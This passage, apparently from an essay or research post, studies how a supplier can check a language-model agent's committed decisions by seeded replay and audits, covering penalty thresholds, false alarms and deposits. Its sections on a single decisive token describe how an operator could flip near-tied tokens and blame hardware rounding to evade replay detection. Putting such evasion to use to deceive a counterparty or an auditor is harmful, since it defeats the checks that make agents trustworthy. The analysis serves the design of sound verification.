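The mixed equilibria require a leader who is willing to randomise. Morgan and Várdy (2005), in *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly*, studied contests in which players choose how much effort to put into winning a prize. The leader always has one best level of effort, so it never randomises. The follower can work out that level and so never pays to observe it, which makes commitment worthless if observation has any price at all. Morgan and Várdy (2013) found the same for standard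 models of firms that compete on price or quantity. An agent that chooses an order size or a price limit from a continuous range could have this problem.

Commitment kept its full value when the follower could pay a small enough cost to see a result that depended on both the leader's effort and luck. Morgan and Várdy give the example of a long jumper who sees how far a rival has jumped, but not how hard the rival tried. Because luck affects the distance, even a follower who knows the effort exactly can learn something from seeing it.

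Suppose an operator tells its agent to inspect, but with 3% of seeds the agent doesn't. A supplier who is sure of the instruction still has to replay the agent with the known seed to learn whether it will inspect a given delivery. If a replay costs 0.02, replaying raises the supplier's expected payoff from 2.03 to 2.04 after that cost, so the supplier replays every delivery. The operator then earns 4.97 by telling the agent to inspect, but only 4.03 by telling it to skip, if the agent fails to follow that instruction equally often. The commitment works even though the operator doesn't randomise its instructions.

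Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, argue more generally that commitment loses its value only if the follower has no doubt about what the leader will do, which they consider unlikely in practice. A seller dealing with a language model usually has some doubt, so Bagwell's result is a weak objection to replay before the action. How often replays are wrong and how willing the seller is to run them matter more.

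### Penalties after the fact

A supplier that audits after a delivery learns the agent's action too late to use it in choosing which parts to ship. But an audit can make the action predictable if the operator expects a penalty for breaking its word. If skipping the inspection costs the operator more than 1 in expected penalties, inspecting is better whatever the supplier ships. The supplier can work this out without a replay, so Bagwell's problem disappears. As with Schelling's bet, the other side has to see the penalty, and a deposit with a third party is easy to show.

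Let a be the probability of an audit, d the probability that an audit detects a deviation, P the penalty and G the operator's gain from deviating. An operator that cares only about its average profit will keep its word if

a × d × P > G

Suppose the gain is $10,000, the supplier audits 5% of deals and an audit catches 90% of deviations. The penalty then has to exceed 10,000 / (0.05 × 0.9), or about $222,000. Other rates give very different figures:

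| Deals audited | Deviations detected per audit | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | $222,000 |
| 50% | 90% | $22,200 |
| 100% | 90% | $11,100 |
| 100% | 10% | $100,000 |
| 100% | 1% | $1,000,000 |

A replay costs cents, so a supplier with the weights can audit every deal. The penalty needed to deter a breach then depends almost entirely on how reliably a replay detects one. Auditing only a few deals makes more sense when each audit requires a visit, for example to a warehouse to see whether a box has been opened.

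Somebody also needs a reason to carry out the audits. If the penalty works, audits find nothing, and a supplier who pays for them may stop doing so. The operator can then deviate safely. The two sides can avoid this by hiring an auditor in advance and using a randomness beacon to select which deals to check.

### What false alarms cost

An audit may also accuse an honest operator. If this happens with probability f per audit, deviating raises the chance of a penalty only from a × f to a × d, so the condition becomes

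a × (d − f) × P > G

If false alarms occur in 1% of audits, the minimum penalty in the first example rises to about $225,000. An honest operator then expects to lose a × f × P, or about $112 per deal. At the minimum penalty, this loss equals fG/(d − f), so it doesn't depend on the audit rate. If false alarms occur in 10% of audits, the expected loss rises to $1,250 per deal, and many operators would prefer not to commit.

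False alarms also make each accusation less convincing. If operators deviate in one deal in 1,000, and the check catches 90% of deviations but also flags 1% of honest deals, only about one accusation in 12 is correct.

The provider's mistakes can also cause an honest operator to fail an audit. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug in Anthropic's service that went undetected for weeks and kept the model from choosing its most likely tokens. An operator renting the service would have sent the correct settings but received output that didn't match them. The contract should therefore specify who pays when the provider is at fault.

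### A single decisive token

The 90% detection rate may be realistic for an operator that uses the wrong seed or a heavily compressed model throughout a long reply. Replay tests find such deviations by combining evidence from hundreds or thousands of tokens. Karvonen and colleagues warn that single tokens "typically do not carry enough signal for reliable decisions". If an operator changes only one token, at a point where the choice was nearly tied, the change looks like a rounding error. The estimates below are inferred from published figures on detection and near ties, because the replay tests measured faults that recur across many tokens.

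Some agents make their whole decision in one token, like the earlier inspection agent, which has a 51% chance of choosing "inspect". If the supplier excuses any mismatch in which the claimed token's total falls short of the winning token's by less than 0.06, about the typical shift between GPU types, the operator can report "skip" whenever "inspect" wins by less than 0.06. This lowers the chance of an inspection to 49.5%, just enough to make cheap parts the supplier's better choice.

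The supplier can accuse fewer honest operators only by excusing larger shortfalls, which lets dishonest operators reverse more decisions. If it excuses shortfalls of up to 0.66, which were rare in honest runs of Llama, an operator can reduce the chance of an inspection to 35%.

Longer reasoning gives the operator more opportunities to steer the decision. Under greedy decoding, a 500-token reply has about five positions where the leading token is less than 0.1 ahead. If changing the token at any one of these positions has an independent 20% chance of producing the decision the operator wants, the chance that at least one of the five changes works is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

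An auditor who sees one such mismatch can't tell whether the operator chose it or the hardware caused it. The probabilities of detection and false alarm are then nearly equal, so d − f is close to zero and no realistic penalty deters the operator.

### What can close the gap

The two sides can require a large margin at the token that states the decision. In the caching experiment, no token with a lead above 3 flipped. If a clear rule in the prompt gives the agent's answer such a lead, the operator can't plausibly blame rounding for the opposite answer. With sampling, a large margin becomes a burden because the seed has to be redrawn after each close result. For two equally likely actions at temperature 1, a margin of 0.66 would mean redrawing about 32% of the time.

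A large margin on the final token doesn't prevent earlier tokens in the reasoning from changing. If one changes, the reasoning that follows may lead to the other decision, also with a large margin. Margins therefore work best for agents that decide in their first few tokens.

Exact reproduction works better than statistical tests for agents that reason at length, because any mismatch then counts as a deviation, even when the candidate tokens were nearly tied. Karvonen and colleagues expect statistical tests to remain necessary because many services mix hardware and software. This mixing is less of an obstacle for two parties who can specify one configuration in their contract.

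In EigenAI's test on matching GPUs, all 10,000 independent runs agreed, so the true mismatch rate is probably below 0.03%. If the supplier audits every deal this way and always catches a deviation, a penalty just above $10,000 is enough to deter one, and false alarms cost an honest operator at most about $3 per deal on average. The supplier still has to make sure that the operator didn't choose the seed or invent part of the input.

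Repeated dealings can penalize cheating even without a deposit, because an operator who cheats risks losing future business. If each deal earns the operator $1,000 and there is a 95% chance of another deal each time, the expected future profit is $19,000. With 90% detection, the expected loss from cheating is $17,100, which exceeds the $10,000 gain. With 10% detection, the expected loss is only $1,900.

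Repetition also helps an auditor detect a pattern. Rounding is as likely to favour the operator as not, so ten near ties would all favour the operator by chance only about once in 1,000 times. But only about 3% of the inspection agent's decisions are within 0.06 of a tie. The auditor would need more than 300 deliveries to collect ten near ties, which would take about 16 years for a supplier with 20 deliveries a year. An auditor could collect ten much sooner by combining records from many suppliers.

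Deposits work even between strangers, but they tie up money. At 5% interest a year, holding $222,000 for a week costs about $214, while holding $11,100 costs about $11. Better detection and more frequent audits allow smaller deposits, which saves an honest operator money too. The contract also has to specify who receives a forfeited deposit. If the supplier gets it, the supplier gains from a false accusation and might replay the agent on whichever GPU produces a mismatch. Having a neutral auditor replay the agent on the agreed machine prevents this.
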